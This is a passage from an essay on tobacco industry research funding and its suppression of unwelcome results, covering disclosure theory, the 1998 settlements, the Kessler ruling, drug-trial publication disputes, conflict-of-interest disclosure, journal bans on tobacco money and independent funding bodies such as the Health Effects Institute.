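Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply the second reason to companies that can decide whether to study their products. Buyers do mark down a silent company's product, but only partly, because the company may never have done the research. With the same scale from 0 to 100, one can calculate how buyers should read silence:

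| Companies that have never studied their product | Risk a rational buyer infers from silence |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10% | 76 |
| 50% | 59 |
| 90% | 51 |

In the third row, a company whose product scores 95 stays silent, and buyers treat the product as a 59. The worse the result, the more the company gains by hiding it. If hardly anyone does research, staying silent does the company almost no harm.

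This describes the tobacco companies' position fairly well. Outsiders did not know that Philip Morris owned INBIFO, so they had no reason to wonder why its hundreds of reports on sidestream smoke were missing from the journals. The company's lawyers also prepared to argue in court that its laboratories were doing no work on biological systems, which encouraged people to assume the company was silent because it had no findings to report.

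*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two reasons in one theory. It assumes that everyone who holds information faces a cost of disclosing it that outsiders can't see. Having no information counts as an infinite cost. Publishing a result might do little harm to one scientist but ruin another who has a harsh contract, and a reader who sees no result can't tell which scientist is keeping quiet.

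Bertomeu and colleagues examined managers' forecasts of company earnings and found that managers volunteer a good deal of bad news. But everyone knows that a listed company has earnings, and the figures will come out in a few months anyway, whereas nobody was expecting a secret laboratory's results by a particular date.

People may not be suspicious enough of silence, even when they have good reason to be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some players held private information and could reveal it or stay silent. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes, and people deciding whether to smoke get that kind of feedback far too late.

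*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* models a biased researcher who does more research when nobody can observe how much they do, and who discloses all of it to prove their honesty. This result depends on readers being sceptical enough to demand proof, and the experiment suggests that many are not.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that companies have more reason to study their products if they can keep quiet about the results. A rule that forces them to publish could therefore leave the public with less information. There is some evidence for this worry, since Philip Morris and Meta may both have decided that it was safer not to know what research would show. Philip Morris gave litigation as its reason for closing DeNoble's laboratory, and the Meta employees who went to Congress said lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on children who used virtual reality devices.

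### Comparing the theories with real careers

The careers in the tobacco files fit parts of each theory. Homburger and the Framingham investigator lost CTR's support after unwelcome results or disagreements, much as Winkle lost his drug company contracts. But Friedman reported harmful effects of tobacco with CTR's money and met no interference, so not every unfavourable result led to the penalty in the worked example. A more threatening result, such as cancer in an animal that had inhaled smoke, may have led to a heavier penalty. Nobody has measured how renewal rates varied with results, although researchers might be able to do so from the companies' files.

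Tobacco companies more likely chose Seltzer and Enstrom for their existing views than bribed them to change their minds. Both had expressed doubts about the evidence before they received the industry grants for which they became best known, though Seltzer may already have had some tobacco money. Braun and colleagues describe amplifying the sceptics as the companies' strategy from the start, and that strategy did not require the companies to create sceptics.

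Wynder is a less clear case, because he kept his main conclusion about smoking throughout the years when Philip Morris supported his foundation. If the money influenced him, it more likely affected what he emphasised and what he left unsaid. An outsider would not be able to tell whether this came from unconscious bias or a deliberate bargain.

DeNoble lost less by speaking out than he must have expected when Philip Morris threatened him. He quickly found another job and later made a living from telling the story. William Farone, who had been director of applied research at Philip Morris, also turned against the company. Salon reports that he and his colleagues had wondered whether they were "being used" or doing something good. Both men were unusually employable, however, and became famous because they spoke. A scientist who quietly softened a paper and kept the grant would seldom appear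 in the record.

### Pressure from public funders and campaigners

Defenders of industry funding often reply, correctly, that public money also comes with pressures, and there are figures to support this.

McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, surveyed researchers who had published trials on diet, exercise, smoking, drug use and sexual health. Of the 98 who answered the questions about funders, 18% reported at least one attempt to delay, alter or suppress the findings. The most common complaint, from 9%, was that the funder had been reluctant to publish an unfavourable result. Two-thirds of these complaints were about government agencies whose main job was not research, and none were about companies.

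The survey is a poor guide to how industry compares with other funders. The sample probably included few company-funded trials, and authors whose funders had suppressed a trial completely could not appear in it. Only half of the authors replied, so the true rate of suppression could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the others had experienced it, to 59%, if all of them had.

An earlier survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists, cited by McCrabb and colleagues, compares employers more directly. About 34% of those working for government reported suppression, against 30% in industry and 5% in universities. Most of it concerned internal communication and the media, so it may have been less serious than blocking a study's publication. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that governments suppress scientists less than industry does.

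Britain's Department of Health had a policy at stake, though no product to sell. Stephen Sedley, a former judge, found that the department had deliberately delayed research on minimum alcohol prices, and that Parliament made a decision on the subject without that research.

Arielle Selya (2026) argues in *Fraud, compromise, and groupthink* that American universities train far more scientists than there are posts, then judge them by the grants they win. She says scientists who stray from the funders' preferred questions see their careers stall. She thinks this helps explain why many health bodies are keener to restrict e-cigarettes than to recommend them to smokers. Her article is an opinion piece on an advocacy group's website, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence.

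But the hypothesis is reasonable, because selection works the same way for any funder. If a public agency renewed only scientists who reported harm from vaping, those whose methods raise false alarms would become more common, just as those with insensitive methods did in the example. Enstrom would probably say that something similar happened to him. California's tobacco-tax programme declined to renew his grant, and his critics held a press conference before the full paper was available. The programme's reviewers may have been right about the merits of his application, so it is hard to prove selection from a single case.

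A scientist who loses one public grant can often apply to another agency with different reviewers, and under an American government grant the institution keeps the data. But the cigarette makers all sold the same product and financed CTR together, so a scientist whom CTR dropped had few other places in the industry to go. Public funding can also be vulnerable to private interests, as Homburger said he found when he approached the National Cancer Institute.

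## 1994 to 2026: court orders, disclosure rules and refusals of tobacco money

None of the scientists described so far could make a cigarette company publish anything or hand over its papers. DeNoble's lever study became public only because a congressman released it. But in 1994 American states began suing the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and as plaintiffs they could demand company papers.

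### The 1998 settlements

Minnesota's lawsuit did the most to open the files. According to the CDC, a depository for the companies' documents opened in November 1995. The companies settled in May 1998. They agreed to dissolve CTR and pay to keep the depository open for ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*. The deal also provided for a $100 million national fund for research on smoking.

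That November the companies reached the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 other states. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Summary of Key Points in the Master Settlement Agreement* lists three bodies that the agreement disbanded: CTR, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The companies may never re-create CTR, but they may re-create the other two under rules meant to bring more oversight, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*. The companies also had to give a new national foundation $25 million a year until 2008 for research on tobacco and other substance abuse. Adjustments later cut this to about $22 million.

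The full agreement (posted by the Idaho Attorney General, 2018) also bars manufacturers from agreeing with one another to suppress research. This ban would outlaw the "Gentlemen's Agreement" that the Department of Justice alleged, but it does not stop a single company from keeping its own results secret, as Philip Morris did in Richmond and Cologne.

Closing the joint bodies did not end industry grants either, since by 2001 Philip Morris was preparing a grant programme of its own. The release of the documents was much harder to undo, because companies could not recall the millions of pages that other people had copied.

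### Judge Kessler's ruling

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly to fight organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury. Shortly before the trial, she found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

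The government wanted the companies to hand over their past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only orders that would prevent future violations. So when Judge Kessler found in August 2006 that the companies had defrauded the public for decades, she could not order them to give up those profits.

The judge found that the companies had at various times suppressed or concealed research results, and destroyed documents, that conflicted with what they were telling the public and the courts. Her finding deserves more weight than the Department of Justice's allegations because she reached it after nine months of evidence from both sides. However, it concerns particular episodes and does not show what share of their research the companies suppressed.

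The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* barred the companies from re-creating "the form or function" of CTR, the Tobacco Institute or the Center for Indoor Air Research, a stricter ban than the 1998 settlement's. It also barred them from calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar". It required them to publish corrective statements on five subjects, including addiction and secondhand smoke. They also had to keep their document websites open until September 2016 and add any documents they produced in later American lawsuits on smoking and health.

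Kessler evidently anticipated that a company might hide things on such a website. She required each site to list the documents the company was withholding and give the reason in enough detail for an opponent to challenge it. Because most trade secrets lose their value with time, the companies also had to review their claims of trade secrecy every three years, whereas DeNoble's lifelong confidentiality agreement had no provision for review.

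The order also forbids public relations or marketing that "misrepresents or suppresses information concerning cigarettes". This is narrower than a duty to publish because it covers what the companies tell the American public. A company that kept a bad result in its files and made no claims on the subject might not break it. People outside the company would learn of the result only if somebody sued and asked for the file.

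#### What survived the appeal

The companies appealed, and the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. In 2009 it upheld most of the remedies and the main findings against the manufacturers. It removed CTR and the Tobacco Institute from the case. It also told Kessler to reconsider some details, including the signs she had ordered for shops and how far the order reached overseas. In 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

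The parties then argued for years about the wording of the corrective statements. Kessler had wanted the first newspaper advertisements to appear 16 weeks after her ruling, but they did not appear until November 2017, and the shop signs went up only in 2023. By then most of the executives responsible for the conduct had retired or died. The ruling put an authoritative account of that conduct on the record, but it was an extremely slow way to tell smokers what the companies had known.

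### Publication rights in two drug studies

Courts act only after the damage is done, and only against companies that someone has sued. A research contract can protect a result before anyone knows what it will be. Two disputes over drugs show what happens when the contract fails to do so.

#### Betty Dong and the thyroid pills

In 1987 Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at UCSF, agreed to compare Synthroid, the leading American thyroid hormone pill, with three cheaper versions of the same hormone. Synthroid's maker, Flint Laboratories, paid about $250,000 for the study and presumably expected its pill to win. Dong's team gave all four pills in turn to 22 women with underactive thyroids. By the end of 1990 they had concluded that the four were equivalent.

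Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next few years attacking the study's methods. The Journal of the American Medical Association accepted the paper anyway in 1994. In January 1995, less than two weeks before it was due to appear, Dong withdrew it. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and the university's lawyers had told her they would not defend her if Boots sued. Boots was then selling its drugs business, which depended heavily on Synthroid. A Boots scientist published a reanalysis of her data that reached the opposite conclusion.

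The Wall Street Journal reported the affair in 1996. The company gave in under pressure from the Food and Drug Administration, and the medical journal published the paper in April 1997. Dong's team estimated that Americans could save $356 million a year by switching to the cheaper pills.

Boots might have been right to criticize the methods. Thyroid specialists continued to argue for years about whether tests like Dong's could detect small differences between pills. But they couldn't debate her study properly until they could read it, and for two years only the company's version was in print.

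#### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug for patients who build up dangerous amounts of iron from repeated blood transfusions. The Canadian company Apotex helped pay for her trials. A contract she signed in 1993 let the company control the release of results until a year after the trial ended.

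By early 1996 Olivieri believed that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, but Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients, and she drafted new consent forms. On 24 May Apotex stopped the trials and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk, but she told the patients anyway. She later reported that the drug might also scar the liver, and the New England Journal of Medicine published her findings in August 1998.

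In 2001 an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers concluded that Apotex was wrong to threaten Nancy Olivieri and that the hospital and the University of Toronto failed to support her properly. The university had been discussing a large donation from Apotex at the time, which was a clear institutional conflict of interest.

Olivieri may have been wrong about the drug. Other researchers, some with Apotex funding, did not find the liver damage she reported, and regulators approved deferiprone in Europe in 1999 and in the United States in 2011 for patients whom other treatments did not suit. But patients deciding whether to stay in a trial need to know that the doctor running it is worried, and they can't wait several years to find out whether she was right.

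#### Better terms, and registration

The two contracts failed in different ways, so the same clause would not have fixed both.

| | Dong | Olivieri |
|---|---|---|
| What the contract allowed | The company could refuse publication for good | The company could keep results secret for a year after the trial |
| A term that would have prevented this | A right to publish after, say, 60 days for the company to comment | A right to warn patients, doctors and regulators at once |
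| What a public register would have shown | A finished study with no published result | Trials that stopped early |
| What would still have been possible | Attacks on the study's methods | Ending the funding |

Sixty days' notice would have been acceptable in Dong's case, because nobody was in immediate danger, but too long for Olivieri's patients. Neither term would have required the company to keep paying. A university can also refuse to sign contracts without these terms. This is safer than leaving each scientist to negotiate, because a scientist who needs the money may accept a bad clause, particularly if the sponsor seems friendly and expects a good result.

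Researchers register a study by stating in a public register, before enrolling anyone, what they will test, on how many people, and which outcomes they will measure. The main American register opened in 2000. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication from 2005, and a 2007 American law required the results of many drug trials to be added to the register, normally within a year of completion.

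Registration would have told doctors that somebody had compared the four pills, and they might then have asked why they had heard nothing, but it would not by itself have released Dong's figures. In the disclosure models, registration removes the excuse that the company may have no information. It also lets outsiders compare a trial's plan with its report, which is how the reviewers cited in *New image, same tactics* found outcomes missing from Juul's trials.

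Trial registers mostly cover trials on people. The tobacco companies' most damaging results came from rats, hamsters and chemical tests, which no trial register would have listed. A laboratory like INBIFO could study sidestream smoke on animals for a decade today and would be no more obliged to announce it than INBIFO was.

### Disclosure rules and how they fail

Disclosure is a weaker requirement than any of these, because it lets funders keep their control as long as authors tell readers about it. Most medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which asks authors to declare who paid for the work and any relevant relationships over at least the previous three years, but editors rarely check these declarations.

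*Smoke and mirrors* (McDonald, McCausland and colleagues, 2023) examined whether authors with conflicts of interest declare them. The researchers asked ten tobacco control experts to name authors who might be leaving out conflicts of interest. Eight took part, and they named 27 people. For the ten named most often, the researchers built funding profiles from LinkedIn, the authors' own declarations and Tobacco Tactics, then compared these with what the authors had declared in 553 publications from 2010 to 2021.

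| Declaration | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 183 | 33% |
| Incomplete | 282 | 51% |
| None | 88 | 16% |

Two-thirds of the publications lacked a full declaration. This figure doesn't show how common the problem is among tobacco researchers in general, because the experts picked these authors on suspicion, and McDonald and colleagues say they were not trying to measure prevalence. The study is more useful for showing how a declaration can fall short.

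Indirect funding is one way tobacco money can go undisclosed. All ten authors had received indirect funding, and six had received no other tobacco money. McDonald and colleagues counted grants from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World as indirect tobacco funding because Philip Morris International financed it. An author who believed the foundation was independent might have left out its grants in good faith, and an editor who had never heard of it would have had no reason to ask.

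The three-year limit also allows relevant payments to go undeclared. A scientist who received a last consulting fee from a cigarette company in January 2020 and submitted a paper in February 2023 could truthfully declare nothing, even if the work began while the company was still paying. Five of the eight experts thought three years was too short. One thought it was reasonable in other fields but wanted stricter rules for tobacco, and another pointed out that a reimbursed train fare and a multimillion-dollar grant need different treatment.

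Poorly designed disclosure forms may explain some of the problem. McDonald and colleagues cite a German journal that replaced its open question with a series of yes-or-no questions, after which the number of authors declaring a conflict doubled, probably because the old form had missed existing conflicts. One of the experts proposed a public register of researchers' interests, which would go further because an author would fill it in once and anyone could check it against a paper.

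*Survey of smokers' reasons for not switching to safer sources of nicotine*, by a University of Alberta group, is an example of full disclosure. It declared an unrestricted grant from a smokeless tobacco company, one member's consulting for the same company in lawsuits and his later post on a British American Tobacco panel, and another member's shares in Johnson & Johnson. The group also said its members wanted smokers to switch to less harmful products, and complained that people wrongly treat company money as the only real conflict of interest. The complaint is partly fair, and it fits the National Academies' definition of a conflict of interest. But readers can see what researchers believe from a paper's argument, while only the researchers and the company know about the money unless it is disclosed.

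### The Philip Morris Japan documents

The older industry documents do not show whether the companies still behave as they did, but a small leak from Japan gives some recent evidence. Shiro Konuma, a doctor who had worked on global health at Japan's Foreign Ministry for 25 years, joined Philip Morris Japan in April 2019 as director of medical and scientific affairs. A smoker himself, he wrote in The Japan Times (2025) that the company's plan to replace cigarettes had attracted him. Its main replacement was Iqos, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. He left within seven months and took documents to journalists.

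*Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) analysed 24 of the documents, which date from 2012 to 2020 and concern two arrangements.

#### The Kyoto study

From 2017 to 2019 Philip Morris paid for a study by Kyoto University academics on products that help people stop smoking. The money went through CMIC, a large Japanese firm that runs research for drug companies. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Science for sale* (2024), CMIC agreed to pay the university 49.5 million yen (about $445,000), then sent Philip Morris Japan a cost estimate that included the same amount. CMIC's contracts with the university do not mention Philip Morris.

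The academics knew who was paying. Leaked emails show that company staff reviewed an outline of the study, suggested changes and wanted to discuss the questions directly with the academics. The university's ethics committee approved the project in July 2018. The university told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the professor in charge had known about the tobacco money but that its official records did not mention it.

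A completion report exists, but Braznell and colleagues could find no publication. Two of the academics later published a paper on heated tobacco in which they declared past funding from CMIC, a research contractor, but did not mention Philip Morris. The declaration technically counted as a disclosure but was of little practical use to readers.

#### The Tokyo consultancy

The company also paid 3 million yen a month (roughly £20,000) to FTI Innovations, a consultancy whose head was a professor at the University of Tokyo. The consultancy introduced the company to prominent doctors, organised academic events and advised on its research. It also planned to bring a company employee to the university as a visiting researcher, though the visit apparently never happened. According to the business plan that the Bureau obtained, the visitor's role would have been to publish research on the economic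 benefits of heated tobacco, for the company to use in tax negotiations.

In June 2019 Konuma emailed senior executives about the payments. He wrote that the head of the consultancy had urged staff to keep the arrangement secret. The company dismissed him in October at the end of his six-month probation. He believes the dismissal was retaliation.

#### What the company and the universities replied

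Philip Morris International said that it had investigated Konuma's allegations thoroughly and found no merit in those of unlawful conduct, and that it had dismissed him for his performance. A spokesperson said that the company's involvement in the Kyoto study had been acknowledged when the results were presented at a conference in Greece in 2021, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Accused of ‘Manipulating Science’*. CMIC said there were no problems with the study.

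The professor said he had never helped place a company employee at the university and that his part-time post did not require him to report other work. The University of Tokyo looked into the matter in 2020 and found no breach of its rules, but advised him on how to avoid the appearance of misconduct.

The acknowledgement in Greece, if it was clear, weakens the charge that the company meant to hide its role permanently, but it came three years too late for the ethics committee. A conference slide is also a poor substitute for a declaration in a journal, because very few people who later read the academics' work would have attended the talk.

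These documents are weaker evidence than the older archive because there are only two dozen and one former employee with a grievance chose them all. Braznell and colleagues belong to a University of Bath research group that campaigns for stricter control of the industry, and the Bureau discloses that the university helps fund its health reporting. But the contracts and emails are real, and neither the company nor Kyoto University disputes that tobacco money paid for the study.

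The documents contain no results, so they do not show that anyone suppressed an unwelcome one. The study may have gone unpublished because it was dull or because the academics ran out of time. The documents do show that a tobacco company could still finance university research in 2018 without the ethics committee learning about it, and that the university's disclosure rules failed to bring the funding to light.

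### Whether disclosure changes what people do

Even if disclosure rules worked and everyone declared everything, readers would still have to know what to do with the information, and experiments on whether they do have had rather discouraging results.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest in 2005. People guessed how much money was in a jar of coins they had seen briefly from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who had looked at it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 on average when they did not have to disclose that incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers trusted the advice less once they knew, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

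The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to push harder, or they may have expected the guessers to discount what they said. A scientist who carefully declares a conflict of interest could write a bolder conclusion for either reason. But the effect in journals is probably smaller, because others may check a scientist's data, while an adviser can add four dollars to a suggestion without penalty.

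In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to American physicians, 269 of whom replied. The researchers varied the quality of the trials and whether the disclosed funder was a drug company or the government. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial. But they marked down the careful trials about as much as the poor ones, so they undervalued good research that companies had funded.

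Peer reviewers, by contrast, seem not to mark papers down for conflicts of interest. In a trial at an American journal of emergency medicine, published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues showed the authors' conflict of interest declarations to some reviewers and not to others. Across about 3,000 reviews, the two groups gave papers almost the same scores. Perhaps the reviewers judged each paper on its contents, as defenders of industry funding would want. They may also not have known how much to lower a score because of a grant.

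The basic weakness of disclosure is that readers learn only that funding may have shaped a result. They usually have no way to find out whether it did, or in which direction. Disclosure is still worth having because Cochrane needs it to repeat its calculations without company-funded studies, and every measurement of the funding effect depends on it.

### Refusing tobacco money

If readers can't correct for tobacco funding, a journal or university can refuse any involvement with it. The argument over whether to do so became heated in the mid-1990s, when a lot of respectable science depended on the money. In a 1992 survey by the American Medical Association, 52 of the 95 medical schools that replied were taking it. Science reported in 1996 that Philip Morris had promised $15 million a year for 15 years to a new institute under Sydney Brenner, a famous molecular biologist.

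From December 1995, two journals of the American Thoracic Society, a body of lung specialists, became the first to reject tobacco-funded papers without review. The philosopher and physician Tristram Engelhardt had argued against this in one of the journals that February. He thought editors should judge science on its merits and asked where the policing would end, since someone who drives an old car also pollutes the air. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan replied that the society existed to prevent lung disease, and that publishing the industry's work gave credibility to companies with a record of obstructing free inquiry. He did not want journals with other purposes to copy the ban.

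The British Medical Journal's editors called the policy "misguided". They warned that if journals systematically left out some studies, anyone reviewing the evidence would reach "false and biased conclusions". The journal adopted its own ban seventeen years later.

| Year | Who | What they refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Two American Thoracic Society journals | Tobacco-funded papers |
| 2004 | International Society for the Prevention of Tobacco Induced Diseases | Tobacco-funded research in the society |
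| 2010 | PLOS Medicine | Tobacco-funded papers |
| 2013 | The BMJ, Thorax, Heart, BMJ Open, Tobacco Control | Tobacco-funded papers |
| 2014 | European Journal of Public Health | Tobacco-funded papers |
| 2024 | BMJ's journals | Also papers by authors with personal financial ties to the industry |

Most of the journal dates come from *Tobacco in Australia*. The society in the second row acted after two posters at its 2004 meeting in Kentucky acknowledged money from Philip Morris's grant programme, as *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* explains.

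#### Whether peer review is enough

The main argument for a ban is that reviewers have to take authors' data on trust. In 2017 Reuters reported on problems in Philip Morris's Iqos trials in Japan, which CMIC managed. People involved described urine samples larger than a human could produce and samples from participants who had not signed consent forms. Reviewers would not have found these problems by reading a manuscript. Braznell and colleagues cite a later systematic review that rated all of the company's heated tobacco trials at high risk of bias.

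Peer review also can't do much about a one-sided literature. *Tobacco in Australia* describes a 2017 analysis of tobacco papers published in a toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-linked authors, 76% drew conclusions that favoured the industry and none drew unfavourable ones.

However, a ban applies to every tobacco-funded result, including those that hurt the industry. If journals had followed today's BMJ policy in 1975, they would have rejected Homburger's finding that cigarette smoke gave hamsters cancer, and the AMA grantees' work on lung disease. CTR wanted to vet what Homburger said in public and would have had little reason to object, so a rule intended to protect the public from the companies could have helped them bury a result.

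This seems to be the best argument against bans, but it mattered more then than now. Tobacco-funded hamster studies are no longer needed to prove that cigarettes cause cancer. But the long-term effects of Iqos and nicotine pouches are still uncertain, and the companies hold much of the data. A regulator can demand that data whatever the journals do, but an independent scientist may have no published studies to use in checking the companies' claims.

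Bans may also encourage concealment. McDonald and colleagues point out that authors have a reason not to mention tobacco money if a journal would reject their paper for it. A ban therefore penalizes authors who disclose tobacco funding more than those who hide it.

#### Scientists and universities

The scientists who had taken the money were divided. CTR's board members mostly saw no harm in it. Baruj Benacerraf, the Nobel laureate whose early work CTR had supported, told Science that he used to understand why scientists accepted the money but was now totally against it. Gary Friedman, who had found CTR a hands-off funder, had become more reluctant to take such money. When he published a CTR-funded study in 1979 showing more heart disease in smokers, CTR issued a press release saying that he had not suggested cause and effect, and that smoking "may or may not be hazardous". Friedman did not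 consider this an attack on him, but he thought it was inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased funder.

His experience suggests that a right to publish does not fully protect research from its funder's influence. CTR did not interfere with the paper, but it told journalists how to interpret it.

Some universities decided for their scientists whether to accept tobacco money. Around 2001 Philip Morris invited nine members of an expert committee on less harmful tobacco products to apply to its new grant programme. One of them, the pathologist Adi Gazdar, wanted to apply, but Kern Wildenthal, the president of his university, the University of Texas Southwestern, stopped him. In a letter quoted in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of*, Wildenthal objected that, even with peer review, the programme existed to benefit the company and remained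 under its control.

Wildenthal had read the terms carefully and was right about who would choose the projects. Gazdar lost a chance at money for research that might have been good, though he was not guaranteed to get it, since CTR had once turned him down.

#### How far the bans reach

Most leading journals have never banned tobacco-funded research. In May 2024, BMJ Group's *Tobacco funded research still appearing in top medical journals* reported that The BMJ and The Investigative Desk, a Dutch journalists' cooperative, had checked 40 leading journals and found that only eight prohibited tobacco-funded studies. Six of the eight were respiratory journals, one was an oncology journal, and one was The BMJ, a general medical journal. None of the ten heart journals had a ban, although smoking is a major cause of heart disease.

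The journalists also found nearly 900 papers, dating back to 1996, with at least one author linked to a tobacco company or its medical subsidiaries. Of these, 27 appeared in 13 journals that had a ban, according to The Medical Republic's *Journals' pages stained with tobacco*. The bans seem to keep most such papers out, though respectable journals without bans are easy to find.

Editors without a ban mostly said they relied on declarations of interest. Ralph Tripp, editor of the journal Vaccines, defended a 2021 Covid vaccine paper by employees of a British American Tobacco subsidiary. He said the journal had accepted it on scientific merit during a pandemic and that the paper promoted nothing. It is hard to see how refusing it would have helped readers. Ruth Malone, a former editor of Tobacco Control, would reply that the company benefits from appearing next to respectable science, regardless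 of the paper's content.

Enforcing a ban on tobacco money can also be awkward. In April 2021 BMJ Open published the protocol for a trial in which smokers with diabetes would switch to vaping or heated tobacco. The journal retracted it in June 2023 after learning that the money came indirectly from Philip Morris International, as Medical Brief's *Vaping paper retracted after Big Tobacco funding discovery* reports. The journal was following its own rule, but the protocol contained no results, and a published protocol is one of the few things that let outsiders notice when a funder later omits an outcome.

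### Vectura: a tobacco company buys the funder

The bans do not account for scientists who end up with a tobacco-owned funder through no choice of their own. Wytse van den Bosch, a Dutch researcher on lung disease, was working with a grant from Vectura, a British inhaler maker, when Philip Morris International bought the company in September 2021 for about £1.1 billion.

Lung specialists were furious that a cigarette maker would profit from treating diseases that cigarettes cause. Six health bodies called the purchase of Vectura "highly unethical and inappropriate", according to Medical Brief. *Tobacco industry's 'wellness' tactic* reports that two conferences on drug delivery dropped Vectura as a sponsor within days. The British Thoracic Society's *Updated BTS statement* bars companies owned by the tobacco industry from taking part in the society's meetings. It also closes membership to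 anyone who has had paid involvement with the industry in the previous ten years.

Rules like these make sense for people who knowingly went to work for a cigarette company, but they also applied to Van den Bosch, who had to answer yes whenever a conference or journal asked whether he had tobacco connections. He was at the start of his career and wanted to become a paediatrician, and he told the journalists it was awkward to find himself suddenly affiliated with a company "whose sole purpose is to sell cigarettes". In *What if… your research is suddenly affiliated with a tobacco manufacturing company?* (2024), he and his colleagues called the societies' reaction understandable but asked the societies to find a way to spare researchers already bound by long-standing agreements. They suggested that the same problem could arise with alcohol or fast food companies.

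The European Respiratory Society published his study in one of its journals despite its own ban, reasoning that the grant dated from 2018, three years before the takeover. This is a sensible rule, since Philip Morris could not have chosen the scientist, the question or the design of a study that began before it owned the funder. It could still have influenced the analysis and the wording. Nicholas Hopkinson, a professor of respiratory medicine at Imperial College London, thought that researchers should cut ties with a funder once a tobacco company takes it over.

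A professor with several grants could easily cut ties, but a junior researcher in the middle of a study might have to abandon patient data that had taken years to collect. A contract clause letting scientists leave with their data and the remaining money if the funder is sold would solve much of this problem. The company would lose nothing unless it sold itself to an owner that scientists wanted to avoid.

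The refusals affected Philip Morris International. It sold Vectura in September 2024 and blamed "unwarranted opposition to PMI's transformation", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Vectura*. Reuters put the price at $198 million, a small fraction of what Philip Morris had paid. The company kept the rest of its medical business and renamed it Aspeya in 2025.

Other organisations were tightening their policies at about the same time. The medical education company Medscape removed courses on quitting smoking that Philip Morris International had paid for, called the deal a "misjudgment" and promised to take no more tobacco money, according to BMJ Group. The BMJ's journals began to exclude authors with personal financial ties to the industry in May 2024. But editors can enforce such a policy only when they know about an author's ties, and many papers still omitted them from the conflict of interest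 statement, according to the 2026 conference abstract on newer nicotine products.

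## 1980 to 2026: independent bodies between the funder and the scientist

A journal or university that refuses tobacco money also gives up the research it would have funded. The alternative is to accept the money but pass it through an independent body, so that the company doesn't control it. The cigarette makers said they had done this in 1954, when they gave TIRC a board of outside scientists, so such a board is evidently not enough to remove the company's control.

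### Conditions for independence

In 2007, thirty researchers, campaigners and funders met in Austin, Texas, to discuss whether their field could accept any form of funding from tobacco companies. Some took such funding themselves, and others thought no tobacco researcher should. Two years later, in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, Cohen, Zeller and colleagues proposed eight criteria for judging any such arrangement. One concerns the good publicity a company might gain, another is whether the arrangement could realistically happen, and the rest are mostly about control.

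Their criteria and the cases described so far suggest seven conditions:

- Guaranteed money: the funder commits itself for years ahead and cannot pull out over a result.
- Board appointments: the funder does not choose the people in charge.
- Choice of questions: the body can study what might hurt the funder, and does.
- Peer review: outside experts judge the proposals and the finished work.
- Data access: other scientists can check the results.
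- Right to publish: scientists can print whatever they find.
- Survival after bad news: the body and its scientists still have funding afterwards.

An outsider can check most of these by reading contracts and bylaws. But no one can tell whether a body will survive reporting findings that harm its funder until it has reported some, which can take decades.

An independent body protects its scientists from an annoyed funder, but it still needs that funder to renew its funding. Its director may therefore avoid subjects that could upset the funder, as a professor with only one grant would. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues wanted a respected outside group to review any such body regularly, perhaps every five years, and publish its verdict.

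### The Health Effects Institute

The usual model is the Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies air pollution. In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), distrusted each other's research. The institute calls the result "dueling, defensive science" in *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to pay jointly for a separate body, and the institute opened in 1980.

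In *Project History and Organization*, Watson quotes the charter of the Health Effects Institute, which commits it to research on the "health effects of emissions from motor vehicles". Unlike the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), whose bylaws had also committed it to study its funders' product, the institute did the research.

#### Two committees

HigherGov, a database of American government grants, describes how the institute chooses its studies. The institute consults the EPA, the companies and others on a five-year plan. About once a year, it invites applications on subjects from the plan. Outside experts assess the applications, and a research committee picks the winners, usually four to eight, and oversees the work. The board of directors reviews the whole selection process before giving final approval.

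When a study is finished, a second committee reviews it and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. In 2025, no member of this review committee sat on the research committee. This separation helps because people who chose a project may be reluctant to admit that it went badly. The institute publishes a report on every study it funds, including those with unwelcome results, and attaches the commentary.

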